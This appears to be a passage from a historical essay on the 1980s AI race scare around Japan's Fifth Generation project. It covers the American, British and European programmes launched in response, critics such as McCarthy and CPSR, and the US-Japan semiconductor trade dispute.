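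Feigenbaum stood to gain from a large American response. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had long funded his group. In 1980 he had helped found a company that later sold tools for building expert systems. According to *Edward Feigenbaum's CV* (Stanford University), he chaired the board of another AI company, Teknowledge, in 1981–82 and joined the board of the computer maker Sperry in 1983. McCorduck's most obvious interest was in the book's sales, which Feigenbaum put at about 500,000 copies, including unauthorised translations.

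In the Computer History Museum interview, Feigenbaum said the book's intended readers included members of Congress and officials who would have to fund AI, as well as business leaders already interested in Japan's rise. He said it "definitely helped sell" DARPA's new computing programme, which then paid for some of his group's research. Garvey concludes that Feigenbaum set out to revive AI by presenting Japan as a threat because the field had lost credibility through unkept promises.

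The interview partly supports that conclusion. It shows that Feigenbaum wanted to influence people with money and knew that Japan would get their attention, but not that he disbelieved his own warning. He had thought since the 1970s that AI and parallel computing belonged together, so a government that invested in both would have impressed him anyway. He was an expert whose beliefs also served his interests, which is a good reason to seek a second opinion.

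Many Americans found the warning believable because Japanese companies had recently overtaken their competitors in cars and consumer electronics, and were gaining fast in memory chips. The American economy was also weak, and expert systems had begun to produce results that companies would pay for. Few readers could judge whether a logic machine would work, but they had seen Japan's success with cars. That success was a poor guide to the Fifth Generation project, because Japanese carmakers had improved a product that engineers already understood, whereas the project depended partly on scientific discoveries that nobody had yet made.

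### McCarthy's objections

John McCarthy, Feigenbaum's Stanford colleague, who had named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, was much less alarmed. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he pointed out that a project with about 40 people was "a tiny part" of Japan's computer effort, although it was due to grow. He thought building parallel machines for logic programming was straightforward engineering and would probably succeed. But he doubted the machines would be very intelligent within ten years, because that required discoveries whose timing nobody could predict.

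McCarthy studied common sense, the everyday knowledge people have, such as that a dropped cup will fall. When he visited ICOT, he asked who was working on it and was told "no-one". He did not think engineers on loan from computer companies for three years were well placed to solve the problem.

McCarthy also objected to the "apocalyptic language" of Western computer scientists, who wrote as if only one country's computer industry could survive. In terms of the game described earlier, they had raised the supposed payoff from winning alone without showing that only one country could win. McCarthy did not see the competition that way, and he noted that the alarm had arrived when journalists were tired of the energy crisis and ready for something else to worry about.

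McCarthy had interests too, as he had invented Lisp, the language American AI researchers preferred to Prolog, and wanted more money for projects that researchers proposed themselves. He opposed an AI programme modelled on Apollo. Apollo's managers could plan the whole project at the start and cut everything that did not serve it, but he argued that nobody could tell in advance which AI research would matter.

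Such visitors' impressions may deserve less weight because, as Donahue suggests in *The Next Generation Computer*, Americans judged the project by the concerns of their own AI research and failed to notice that the Japanese had different objectives. That may explain some of the disappointment, but McCarthy's question was fair, since he took common-sense reasoning to be one of the project's stated goals. His forecast also proved accurate, as ICOT built fast parallel machines but did not make them broadly intelligent.

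In 1983 Joseph Weizenbaum, another American AI scientist, raised the simpler objection that leading American researchers had made nearly identical claims in 1958, when they said that machines that think, learn and create already existed. Those predictions had failed, which was reason to doubt the Japanese timetable as well.

### Was the race a Western invention?

The historian Colin Garvey goes further than McCarthy. In a 2019 article in the *Pacific Historical Review*, he calls the project the first large national AI programme free of military influence and corporate profit motives, and describes it as open, international and directed at public goods. The project had no plans for commercial products. American experts still presented it as an economic threat, and governments believed them and funded their own programmes.

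There is good evidence that the project was open. MITI appealed to foreign institutes to take part, and ICOT held international conferences and received foreign visitors. It worked with research organisations in Britain, Sweden and France and with some American laboratories. In April 1984 Fuchi told Ahl that America and other countries should cooperate on the new computers "instead of competing for short-term gains".

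Openness also suited MITI's purposes. Foreigners had long accused Japan of copying their technology. MITI wanted the project to prove that Japan could invent, so it needed foreign scientists to see the results. Japan could therefore pursue a techno-nationalist aim by giving knowledge away. Treleaven observes in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the conferences and committees also collected information from around the world and passed it quickly to Japanese companies.

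Garvey's account of the project's motives is too generous. The Japanese planning document that Feigenbaum and McCorduck quote promised to foster technology for Japan's own computer industry and to "provide our country with bargaining power". Most of ICOT's researchers came from computer manufacturers and could be expected to use what they had learned at ICOT when they returned. Carl Hewitt, a critic of logic programming, argues in *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009) that MITI hoped to follow its success in memory chips by taking over the computer industry. Hewitt gives little direct evidence of an aim that large, but an industry ministry is very unlikely to have spent ¥54 billion without hoping that Japanese industry would benefit.

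Furukawa gave a more moderate account, recalling that MITI's planners were discussing moving from catching up with foreign technology to riskier research that would contribute to world science. He wrote this in 1993, when a scientific purpose was easier to defend than a commercial one. But the planners could sincerely have wanted both to contribute to science and to help Japanese firms, since the two goals were compatible.

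Outsiders had reason to take the commercial danger seriously, because MITI's earlier projects suggested that its research would sometimes reach the market. Its joint research on chips in the late 1970s had strengthened Japanese manufacturers. A ¥22 billion pattern-recognition project that ran from 1971 to 1980 led to products such as post office machines that read addresses.

MITI's record in software was much worse. Cusumano (1989), in *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*, describes a series of embarrassing failures. In 1966 MITI set up a joint company to create a common programming language for three manufacturers' computers, then closed it six years later without having produced one. From 1976 to 1981, seventeen firms spent ¥7.5 billion on an automated "software factory". They produced about twenty tools, most of them for a language that few programmers used and a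 style of working that was already becoming outdated.

The Fifth Generation project's hardest goals were in software, so MITI's record in software was the better guide to what the project could achieve. Feigenbaum and McCorduck could have used that record, because both earlier projects had ended by the time they were writing. They had some basis for their description of Japanese intentions, but they overestimated what Japan was likely to achieve.

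Garvey is right that Americans largely invented the race to dominate the world through AI, although MITI did want to compete with the American computer industry. The alarm then helped to produce the competition that people feared. Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, writes that the Japanese announcement set off a global contest lasting more than a decade, as the United States, Britain and Europe started programmes in response.

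The episode also weakens the idea that transparency is enough to prevent a race scare. Satellite photographs had ended the missile gap scare, but Feigenbaum and McCorduck had already visited ICOT and described it accurately. Photographs of the laboratory would not have changed their minds, because they disagreed with McCarthy about what forty people could achieve in ten years and what that would be worth.

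The alarm did not stop scientific cooperation. When ICOT held a workshop in 1992 to evaluate its work, the guests included scientists from two parts of the US federal research system, the National Institutes of Health and Argonne National Laboratory. Safety was not a subject of this cooperation. When Feigenbaum and McCorduck imagined AI slipping "out of our control", they were worried that American industry, living standards and defence would suffer if the United States lost its place in the technology.

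### Failure or basic research?

On 5 June 1992 the *New York Times* reported that the project was "fizzling to a close" after spending $400 million. According to the article, which appears in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government had just offered to give the software away, even to foreigners. Fuchi remarked that critics had once called the project reckless and now complained that it had failed to reach its grand goals.

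The foreign scientists at ICOT's workshop were kinder to the project. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* explains that it had invited leading researchers who had "cooperated and encouraged" the project, so they were hardly neutral. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, joked that the "Logic Programming Mafia" had stood up one after another to praise the work and urge MITI's officials to keep the institute open. He then conceded that a view shared by so many might be sensible.

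Even these friendly reviewers admitted that the project had brought few practical benefits. Gallaire praised the science but was disappointed that neither users nor computer makers were doing much with it. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, put the economic impact so far at close to zero, though he thought this the wrong test for basic research. In his view, the people who called the project a failure had overreacted twice, first by speaking of a technological war and then by blaming the project when their fears did not come true.

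Some later evaluations were more favourable. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that industrial competitiveness "was never the goal" and that the project succeeded as basic research for the international community. Odagiri and colleagues (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, found that it had spread knowledge well, but doubted that it was a model for future projects. They also found that a temporary institute was an effective way to bring researchers together in a country where few people changed employers. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* credits the project with training a generation of Japanese researchers in subjects that the country had neglected.

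The claim that competitiveness was never a goal is hard to reconcile with the planners' talk of bargaining power. The free software is also weak evidence of the original purpose, since MITI gave it away after the manufacturers had shown little interest in it. But Fuchi was defending the project as basic research well before 1992. In 1984, during the project's first stage, he told Ahl that companies could look after short-term benefits by themselves. He also said it was unrealistic to expect, within ten years, the gains in fishing and energy management that Feigenbaum had described.

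It is reasonable to call the project a failure when judged against the vision that its planners presented in 1981 and that Feigenbaum and McCorduck spread. It did fairly well against its narrower technical goals, reaching the lower part of its target speed range with about half the planned number of processors. It also trained many engineers for about half the public money that Americans had expected Japan to spend. Garvey notes that the Americans who later dismissed the project did not apply the same test to the programmes Western governments had started in response.

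## What the United States, Britain and Europe did about the Fifth Generation

The United States, Britain and the European Community started large computing programmes within three years of Japan's announcement. The American one, DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, cost about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, more than twice what the Japanese government spent on the Fifth Generation project. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the fullest account of it. DARPA commissioned the book but withdrew its funding before Roland and Shiman finished, so they had little reason to flatter the agency.

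### How DARPA sold the Strategic Computing Initiative

Robert Kahn, a co-inventor of the internet's basic protocols, ran DARPA's computing office. In 1981 he told the agency's new director, Robert Cooper, that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress. He also thought that tight budgets in the 1970s had left university researchers with more ideas than money. Kahn made his case to Cooper just as Japan was presenting its Fifth Generation project, but Roland and Shiman treat the timing as a coincidence.

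Japan soon became the justification. In September 1982 Kahn proposed spending $648 million to $730 million over six years, and argued that AI was "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". He wanted most of the money to go into a broad base of technology. He expected better chips to make faster computers possible, faster computers to run better AI programs, and military uses to follow. He could not predict those uses, and compared being asked to do so to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark what they were going to find.

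Cooper, an engineer who had run a NASA space centre, thought Congress would not pay for that. He wanted named military products with delivery dates. Kahn's next draft, in May 1983, included some and replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the rival. Cooper was still dissatisfied. While Kahn was in hospital that September, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a chip-design specialist who had just joined DARPA, lead a rewrite.

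The plan of October 1983 reversed Kahn's reasoning. Three military applications would determine what the AI programs had to do, and the programs would determine what computers and chips DARPA needed. The applications were a self-driving vehicle for the army, a computerised assistant for air force pilots, and a battle management system for the navy. Kahn agreed to supply the timetables on condition that the plan named no author.

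Cooper, Kahn and Conway then adjusted their case to each audience. They told researchers about the new money and equipment, which would not come out of existing grants, before mentioning Japan. They stressed weapons and the Cold War to the Reagan administration and the armed services.

They stressed Japan when dealing with Congress, whose members were more worried about it than the administration or most computer scientists were. Feigenbaum had testified to Congress about the Japanese challenge. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that the administration seemed indifferent to that challenge. Cooper had asked for $50 million for the first year, and Battista urged him to spend substantially more.

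Cooper and Kahn visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind in AI and had chosen the wrong technical path. Cooper later admitted that he had nevertheless used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress, and that he had gone to Japan to collect material for that purpose. This is threat inflation even on Rosenberg's strict definition, which requires deliberate exaggeration. The evidence of deliberate exaggeration is much stronger for Cooper than for Feigenbaum, who may have believed his own warning.

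Japan's Fifth Generation project helped Kahn justify the Strategic Computing Initiative, which he already wanted, but did not cause it. Without the Japanese project, Kahn might still have obtained some of the money, because Reagan was rapidly increasing military research, but he would probably have had a harder time in Congress and might have had to settle for less.

### What the money achieved

The table compares the three original applications with what DARPA got.

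| Application | Target in October 1983 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving land vehicle | Cross 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back | Averaged 14 km/h on a road in 1987; DARPA cancelled it in 1988 |
| Pilot's associate | Help a pilot in real time with navigation, tactics and mission plans | Some useful parts, but DARPA cancelled it before it became a full assistant |
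| Naval battle management | Assess enemy forces, propose and simulate strikes, write plans and explain them | Two planning programs that the navy found useful |

The vehicle was an eight-wheeled box about ten feet high, built by the aerospace company Martin Marietta. Its software looked for the edges of the road, but dirt on the asphalt, shadows and low sun reflecting off polished pebbles interfered with this. A program that worked on flat ground failed on hills, and one written for hills failed on curves. In its first public test, in May 1985, the vehicle covered about a kilometre of road at roughly walking pace. By the summer of 1987 it could choose its own route across rough country and drive around bushes and gullies, which no vehicle had done before.

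DARPA's schedule made the work harder. The vehicle was supposed to use computers and vision programs that other researchers in the initiative were still inventing, but Martin Marietta had to give a public demonstration every few months. Its engineers bought existing equipment and had little time to test the universities' experimental work. The army, the intended customer, showed little interest. One officer complained that the vehicle would be an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white.

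The battle management programs did better partly because the navy wanted them. DARPA installed early versions at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, where officers used them and asked for changes. By 1987 one program took 90 minutes to do work on ship readiness that had taken the staff 15 hours. The task was also easier for the AI of the time, because rules about a ship's fuel and repairs are much easier to write than rules for recognising a road.

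DARPA had hoped that one general expert system would serve all three applications. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, quotes a target of 30,000 rules, applied at 12,000 rules per second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules. The agency gave the main contracts to Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two companies that Feigenbaum had helped to found. Neither produced a general system, and in the late 1980s a new head of the computing office, Jacob Schwartz, decided to end their contracts. Faster computers arrived but did not make the expert systems much more intelligent, and McCarthy had expected the same of ICOT's machines.

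Congress also cut military research in late 1985, and a deficit-reduction law brought further cuts. In the first half of 1986 the computing office's share of the initiative fell from $123.5 million to $83.4 million. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) attributes the initiative's decline to both the cuts and the lack of technical progress. The cuts probably delayed the applications, but another $40 million a year would probably not have produced a vehicle that could scout 50 kilometres of open country, since nobody had solved the underlying problem of vision.

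Some of the research was valuable. By the end of the programme, computers could recognise continuous speech from any speaker, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, as the plan had promised. DARPA helped several makers of parallel computers turn designs into working machines, which scientists used for large calculations. It also supported MOSIS, a service that let students and researchers submit a chip design and receive a working chip within about two months. Kahn had started MOSIS before the initiative, so it did not depend on the scare.

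The largest claim is for DART, a program added later that planned the movement of troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War. According to *ARPA and SCI*, DARPA's director, Victor Reis, thought DART had repaid thirty years of the agency's spending on AI within months. He may be right, but the claim depends on an estimate of how badly the military would have planned without it. *ARPA and SCI* also traces today's self-driving cars back to the cancelled vehicle, through DARPA's driverless car races in the 2000s. The link is plausible because Carnegie Mellon University, which worked on vision for the initiative, kept improving its own vehicles after the cancellation.

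Roland and Shiman conclude that the initiative failed to produce machine intelligence but probably used its money as well as any government research programme and better than most. They find that the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade. They give the initiative only part of the credit, since private companies did much of the work and Japan's project was not on course to overtake them.

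### MCC and the 1984 antitrust law

American companies also organised a response. In early 1982 William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, invited industry leaders to a meeting in Florida that led to the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Its members would pay for long-term research together and then compete to sell the results. MCC set up in Austin, Texas, and hired Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, to run it.

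Clifford wrote in late 1983, in the magazine report *Dreaming Up the Future Computer*, that MCC had 13 member companies and expected to spend $50 million to $100 million a year. Norris said the need to cooperate came "principally from the Japanese threat". He had also proposed banning Japanese graduate students from American universities, without success.

He had in mind a broader threat than the Fifth Generation project. Japanese companies were already taking sales from American makers of memory chips, printers and display terminals. Some MCC members also feared IBM, which sold nearly as much electronic equipment as all 13 of them combined. Clifford quotes a Senate aide who thought that IBM's expansion and the deregulation of telecommunications had helped create interest in the consortium. IBM and AT&T, the two American companies best able to match the Japanese effort alone, did not join.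 MCC was therefore a response to real competition that went beyond the Fifth Generation project.

The companies worried that joint research might break antitrust law, under which a competitor could sue for three times its losses. The Justice Department had informally approved MCC, but its backers wanted legal protection. Supporters of changing the law pointed out that Japan allowed joint research ventures. In October 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which told courts to weigh the benefits of a venture against any harm to competition, and limited damages to actual losses if the venture had registered with the government. Roland and Shiman report that more than 173 groups had registered by 1991. The law cost taxpayers very little, and its usefulness did not depend on whether the Fifth Generation project succeeded.

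MCC itself was less successful. It had 21 members by 1985, and companies put about $300 million into it over its first eight years, but many joined and then left. It developed useful methods for designing and packaging chips, but did not give its members a decisive lead over Japan. MCC also started Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday common sense as rules that a computer could use. McCarthy had found nobody at ICOT working on this problem. Cyc became a separate company in the 1990s, and MCC's members voted to close the consortium in 2000.

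### Alvey and ESPRIT

*Project START*, an article in a computing journal, presents MCC, Britain's Alvey programme and Europe's ESPRIT as responses to the Japanese challenge. That description fits Alvey best. British officials and scientists attended the Tokyo conference in October 1981 and came home alarmed. In 1982 the government asked a committee under John Alvey, a senior engineer at British Telecom, to recommend a response. The programme began in 1983 with about £350 million for five years, £200 million from the government and the rest from industry.

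British AI researchers had their own reasons to welcome the Japanese announcement. In 1973 a report by the mathematician James Lighthill had severely criticised their field, and public funding had shrunk. The announcement gave them a chance to recover that funding, but there is no sign that the government would have spent so much at that time without Japan.

Alvey paid for about 200 joint projects between companies and universities. An official evaluation published in 1991 found that the programme had produced good research and taught British companies to work together, but had not made the industry more competitive. The government declined to fund a successor of similar size. In 1990 the Japanese computer maker Fujitsu bought 80 per cent of ICL, Britain's largest computer company and a leading participant in Alvey.

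ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme for Research in Information Technology, was larger. Garvey puts its budget at $1.5 billion over five years. Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, had begun planning joint research with Europe's twelve largest electronics companies by 1980. Member governments approved a pilot phase in December 1982, ten months before DARPA finished its plan. These dates do not support Garvey's claim that the size of the American initiative inspired ESPRIT. The main programme started in 1984, with the Community and the participants each paying about half.

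Davignon worried that European companies were weak against both American and Japanese competitors, especially IBM. The Japanese project helped him persuade governments to pay for a plan he already wanted, as it had helped Kahn. ESPRIT continued in several phases until 1998 and led companies from different European countries to do research together and agree on technical standards. European computer makers still lost ground, partly because shared research did little to help them sell computers.

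### The computer scientists who objected

The strongest warnings about the dangers of military AI came from computer scientists in California. In October 1981, the month of the Tokyo conference, researchers at a Xerox laboratory started an electronic discussion group about computers and nuclear war. It became Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which incorporated in March 1983. Two weeks later Reagan announced a plan to defend against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars.

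CPSR's first objection was to weapons that would kill without a human decision. DARPA described its land vehicle as a scout, but CPSR expected it to become a robot tank. The group asked who would write the vehicle's rules for opening fire, and how it would recognise friendly soldiers or a child in its path. CPSR also argued that anyone who accepted money from the initiative, even for work on chips or language processing, would be helping to build such weapons.

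Their second objection concerned nuclear war. A defence against missiles would have to act within minutes of a launch, perhaps too quickly for the president to decide. It would also need an enormous computer program that nobody could test under real conditions. CPSR's members thought such a program would certainly contain errors, and an error might start a war. Severo Ornstein and Terry Winograd, two of the group's leaders, considered AI too unreliable to have any control over nuclear weapons.

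When Cooper testified about missile defence, Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked whether the president would have time to make an informed decision before the system fired. Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical and grew irritated when they repeated it. Biden told him that he did not want the programme "in the hands of a man like you". The exchange convinced members of CPSR that Cooper should not be in charge of Strategic Computing either.

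Elsewhere the objections had little effect. CPSR's opposition even improved the initiative's reputation in the Pentagon, where officers liked hearing that it might produce fighting machines. Most researchers accepted its funding. Salisbury recounts that in 1984 Ornstein and his co-authors criticised the plan in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists for "unwarranted optimism". Two eminent engineers on a Pentagon advisory panel, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, also doubted that AI was ready for the proposed uses. The panel reported their dissent in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the programme.

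Many members of CPSR suspected that Strategic Computing was a cover for missile defence, but Roland and Shiman found no evidence of this. Cooper privately doubted that missile defence would work and helped to move missile defence research out of DARPA. CPSR was right, however, that the technology would not be limited to scouting. In 1986 DARPA added a project for aircraft and bombs that would find and attack targets behind enemy lines by themselves. After the budget cuts, the computing office also accepted money from the missile defence programme, totalling $209 million by 1992.

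Rivalry with Japan did little to defeat these objections. Cooper helped get the initiative through Congress by citing the Japanese threat, but the armed services wanted the machines and researchers wanted the grants whatever Japan was doing. Americans also shared the danger with the Soviet Union, because a computer's false alarm could have destroyed both countries. An agreement with Japan, which had no nuclear weapons, could not have removed that danger.

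### Japan's offers of joint research

Japan several times offered joint research in this period, and the offers show how the United States treated cooperation with a country it regarded as a technological rival. No known offer from Japan, the United States, Britain or Europe was for joint work on AI safety.

Scientists cooperated with ICOT throughout the scare. The institute agreed with the US National Science Foundation, the French computing institute INRIA and Britain's Department of Trade and Industry to host visiting researchers. It also worked with Argonne National Laboratory on theorem-proving programs. These exchanges were small, and they continued while Cooper was presenting Japan to Congress as an opponent.

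In 1987 the Japanese prime minister, Yasuhiro Nakasone, proposed the Human Frontier Science Program to the leaders of the other large industrial democracies. It would pay for international teams to study the brain and the molecular machinery of living things. American officials were wary at first. They suspected Japan wanted easier access to American science, and they did not want to pay for a programme they had not designed. The United States joined anyway when the programme began in 1989, and Japan provided most of the money. American scientists have received many of its grants.

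The Intelligent Manufacturing Systems programme met more resistance. In 1989 Japan proposed that companies and universities from several countries develop automated factories together. MITI took the idea to American engineers and companies without first agreeing it with their government. The US Commerce Department and the European Commission objected, fearing that Japan would gain Western skill in software and systems design while sharing little of its own knowledge of production. The governments then negotiated rules on who could take part and who would own the results, and ran a trial from 1992 to 1994. The full programme began in 1995 with the United States as a member.

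Japan's next large computing project was closer to AI. The Real World Computing programme was to run for ten years, and *MITI's real world computing program* (Kahaner, 1992) describes it as the replacement for the Fifth Generation project. MITI invited foreigners from the start, and in January 1992 it briefed them on how the programme would work (Kahaner, 1992, *MITI Briefing about Real World Computing Program*). Many countries took part. *Japan's MITI Real World Computing Program features focus on* (Jacobson, 1992), a note posted online in February 1992, reports that the United States preferred to cooperate only on devices that combine light and electronics, under an existing science agreement with Japan.

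The result was the Joint Optoelectronics Project. A researcher in Japan or the United States could design an experimental device, and a broker would find a company in either country to make it. NIST, the American standards agency, describes the project as part of Japan's $700 million programme, which paid for the brokers in both countries. Officials from the two governments managed the project together, and NIST lists DARPA, then called ARPA, among the American agencies involved.

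This is a partial case of crowding out, though of research rather than safety cooperation. Japan made a real offer, and the United States accepted only a small part of it at a time when many American officials feared losing technology to Japan. Their fear is a likely reason for the narrow choice, but we would need records of the American decision to rule out others, such as a lack of interest in the rest of the programme. The part that went ahead worked well. NIST's *International Joint Optoelectronics Project Completes Seven Years of Success* credits the project with giving researchers in both countries unprecedented access to advanced computing research while protecting their intellectual property. NIST helped run the project and had reason to praise it, but the project ran for seven years, which shows that the two governments could agree on rules for sharing technology in a field where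 their companies competed.

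## The semiconductor dispute between the United States and Japan

American losses to Japan in memory chips were much easier to measure than the threat from the Fifth Generation project. The dispute was mainly about dynamic random-access memories (DRAMs), which hold data while a computer is working on it. In 1978 American companies had 70 per cent of the world DRAM market and Japanese companies had less than 30 per cent. By 1986 the American share had fallen to 20 per cent and the Japanese share had risen to 75 per cent, according to *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996). Japanese companies kept more than 70 per cent until about 1990. Douglas Irwin, an economist, worked during the dispute for the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, which doubted much of the American industry's case.

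Each generation of DRAM stored about four times as much as the last, so a company that was late with a new generation could lose most of its sales within months. American chipmakers invested cautiously after the recession of 1974–75 and could not meet demand when it recovered. Japanese companies filled the gap, and by 1979 they had 40 per cent of the market for 16-kilobit chips, which store about 16,000 binary digits. They kept investing through the next downturn and had 70 per cent of the market for 64-kilobit chips by the end of 1981. Four years later Texas Instruments and Micron were the only American companies still making DRAMs for sale, although IBM and AT&T made them for their own equipment.

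The Japanese chipmakers were large electronics companies with close ties to banks, so they could afford to build factories during a slump. From 1978 to 1985 they spent about 28 per cent of their sales on plant and equipment, compared with 16 per cent for American chipmakers. Their chips were also more reliable. In 1981 the computer maker Hewlett-Packard reported far fewer defects in Japanese 16-kilobit chips than in American ones. American chipmakers put much of the blame on MITI, which had spent $200 million on joint chip research between 1976 and 1979. In *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (1996), Irwin writes that the industry's sympathisers "wholly exaggerated" MITI's role.

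DRAMs made up only about 7 per cent of American chip purchases in 1985, and American companies still led in microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. But Japan was gaining in other chips too. In 1985 each country had about 45 per cent of the world market for all semiconductors, and Japan then moved ahead. Unlike the missile gap, this scare began with a real loss. People disagreed about what caused the loss and how far it would spread.

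### The complaints of 1985

The dispute escalated when computer sales slowed. The price of a 64-kilobit DRAM memory chip fell from about $3 in early 1984 to 75 cents in mid-1985, and the price of a 256-kilobit chip fell from $31 to $3. American companies accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, which under American law means charging less in the United States than at home. If the home price is below cost, officials instead compare the American price with their estimate of the full cost plus a profit of at least 8 per cent.

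Chipmakers can easily fail this test in a slump. Suppose a factory costs $100 million and makes 50 million chips before it becomes obsolete, and each chip takes 50 cents of materials and labour. The full cost is then $2.50 a chip. If the market price falls to $1, the owner loses $1.50 a chip measured against full cost, but each sale still brings in 50 cents more than the materials and labour cost. The owner will therefore keep selling, whether or not it wants to ruin its competitors.

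The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that Japanese companies lost billions of dollars selling chips in the United States in this period, often below cost. However, Irwin notes that the one Japanese company with verifiable figures for 64-kilobit chips made a profit of more than 8 per cent on them in early 1985. A US government working group attributed three-quarters of the fall in American chipmakers' revenue that year to weak demand and a quarter to lost market share.

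The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' lobby, filed the first complaint on 14 June 1985 under section 301 of the Trade Act, which lets the US government retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. The SIA pointed out that American companies had 83 per cent of the chip market at home and 55 per cent in Europe, but only 11 per cent in Japan. Japan had abolished its import quotas in 1975, yet the American share there had hardly changed since.

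These figures were suggestive, but the SIA could not identify a current Japanese government rule that kept American chips out. Japan's largest chipmakers were also its largest chip buyers, and they preferred their own chips and those of companies they had dealt with for years. Foreign chipmakers already had nearly 20 per cent of the Japanese market, not counting the chips that companies made for their own use.

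Ten days after the SIA filed its complaint, Micron, a small company in Idaho, accused four Japanese companies of dumping 64-kilobit DRAMs. The SIA never filed a dumping complaint, because IBM and other members bought large numbers of chips and wanted low prices. In September Intel and two other members filed a complaint over EPROMs, chips that keep their data when the power is off. In December the Commerce Department opened a case on newer DRAMs without waiting for a company to file a complaint. It eventually calculated that Japanese prices were too low by an average of 21 per cent for the older DRAMs and, in a preliminary finding, 40 per cent for the newer ones. Unless the two countries settled, the United States would impose duties of about that size.

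### The 1986 agreement

Negotiators reached a settlement on 30 July 1986, and the two governments signed it on 2 September. The United States suspended the dumping cases. In return, each Japanese company had to give the Commerce Department its production costs. Every three months, the department would use those costs to set a minimum price for the company's sales in the United States, so more efficient companies could charge less.

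If a price floor had applied only in the United States, American computer makers would have paid more for chips than their foreign competitors, and American chipmakers would have faced cheap Japanese chips in Europe and Asia. The Japanese government therefore agreed to monitor costs and export prices in other countries "in order to prevent dumping". American officials took this as a promise to stop the dumping, but MITI later denied that it was responsible for doing so.

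The third part of the settlement was in a secret letter about Japan's own market. In it the Japanese government recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies' share would rise to "slightly above 20 percent" within five years, and said it considered this possible. The Americans treated the figure as a commitment, but the Japanese denied they had guaranteed anything. The secrecy hurt the American side because it could not publish the text to support its reading. The US trade representative's office withheld the letter even from other American agencies, although the *Financial Times* had printed part of it before the negotiations ended.

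MITI had no legal power to make Japanese companies raise their prices or buy foreign chips. It issued forecasts that encouraged them to produce less, and it could delay export licences for those that ignored it. For months this had little effect outside the United States. Traders bought cheap chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States by car. At a price difference of $2 a chip, a full boot was worth more than $40,000. When MITI asked for a 10 per cent production cut in February 1987, the SIA accused it of creating "artificial shortages", although MITI had almost no other way to raise prices.

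### The tariffs and who paid for the agreement

On 17 April 1987 President Reagan imposed tariffs of 100 per cent on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. His administration attributed $135 million to continued dumping in other countries and $165 million to slow progress in opening Japan's chip market, where the foreign share had risen only from 8.5 to about 9 per cent. This was the first American trade retaliation of this kind against Japan since the Second World War. Japanese companies then followed MITI's instructions more closely, and by November Reagan had lifted the tariffs imposed over dumping.

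Japanese chipmakers profited from the restrictions. The price of a 256-kilobit DRAM in the United States rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, when it would normally have fallen. Market analysts estimated that Japanese companies made $1.2 billion in 1988 on one-megabit DRAMs alone. A boom in computer sales explains much of the rise, but the production cuts had also discouraged Japanese companies from adding capacity. EPROM prices did not jump in the same way, probably because American companies had stayed in that business and buyers had more choice.

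Irwin quotes a rough estimate by the economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott that American chipmakers gained $260 million and foreign ones $835 million, while American buyers lost $1.2 billion. The net American loss was about $940 million. Hufbauer and Elliott also estimated that American chipmakers gained about 2,300 jobs, and another economist calculated that computer makers lost one job for each one the agreement saved. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, adds that the price floor did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy memory more cheaply than their American rivals.

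Some critics exaggerated these costs. In *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire*, Bryan Johnson (1996) writes that the agreement "nearly destroyed America's computer industry". American computer makers shipped $59.8 billion of equipment in 1989, so even if they had borne the whole $1.2 billion, the cost would have been about 2 per cent of their sales.

High prices also attracted new competitors. The South Korean companies Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai were not subject to the agreement and expanded quickly. Samsung overtook Toshiba as the world's largest DRAM maker in the early 1990s. American companies did not return to the business. In 1989 seven of them, including IBM, backed a joint DRAM manufacturer called U.S. Memories, but it collapsed in January 1990 because other large computer makers would not commit to buying its chips.

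### Chips and national security

Security had little to do with the trade agreement. The Central Intelligence Agency was worried about dependence on foreign chips, but the National Security Council opposed trade action against an important ally, and the Defense Department stayed neutral. Some Pentagon officials were happy to buy cheap Japanese components. Over the next year, the security argument became much more prominent.

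In October 1986 the Japanese computer maker Fujitsu agreed to buy 80 per cent of Fairchild Semiconductor, one of Silicon Valley's oldest chipmakers. The US commerce and defence secretaries objected, partly because Fairchild supplied chips for American weapons and supercomputers. Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987. Fairchild already had a foreign owner, the French-controlled oil services company Schlumberger, so officials were objecting to Japanese ownership in particular. An American competitor, National Semiconductor, bought Fairchild later that year for $122 million, much less than Fujitsu had been expected to pay.

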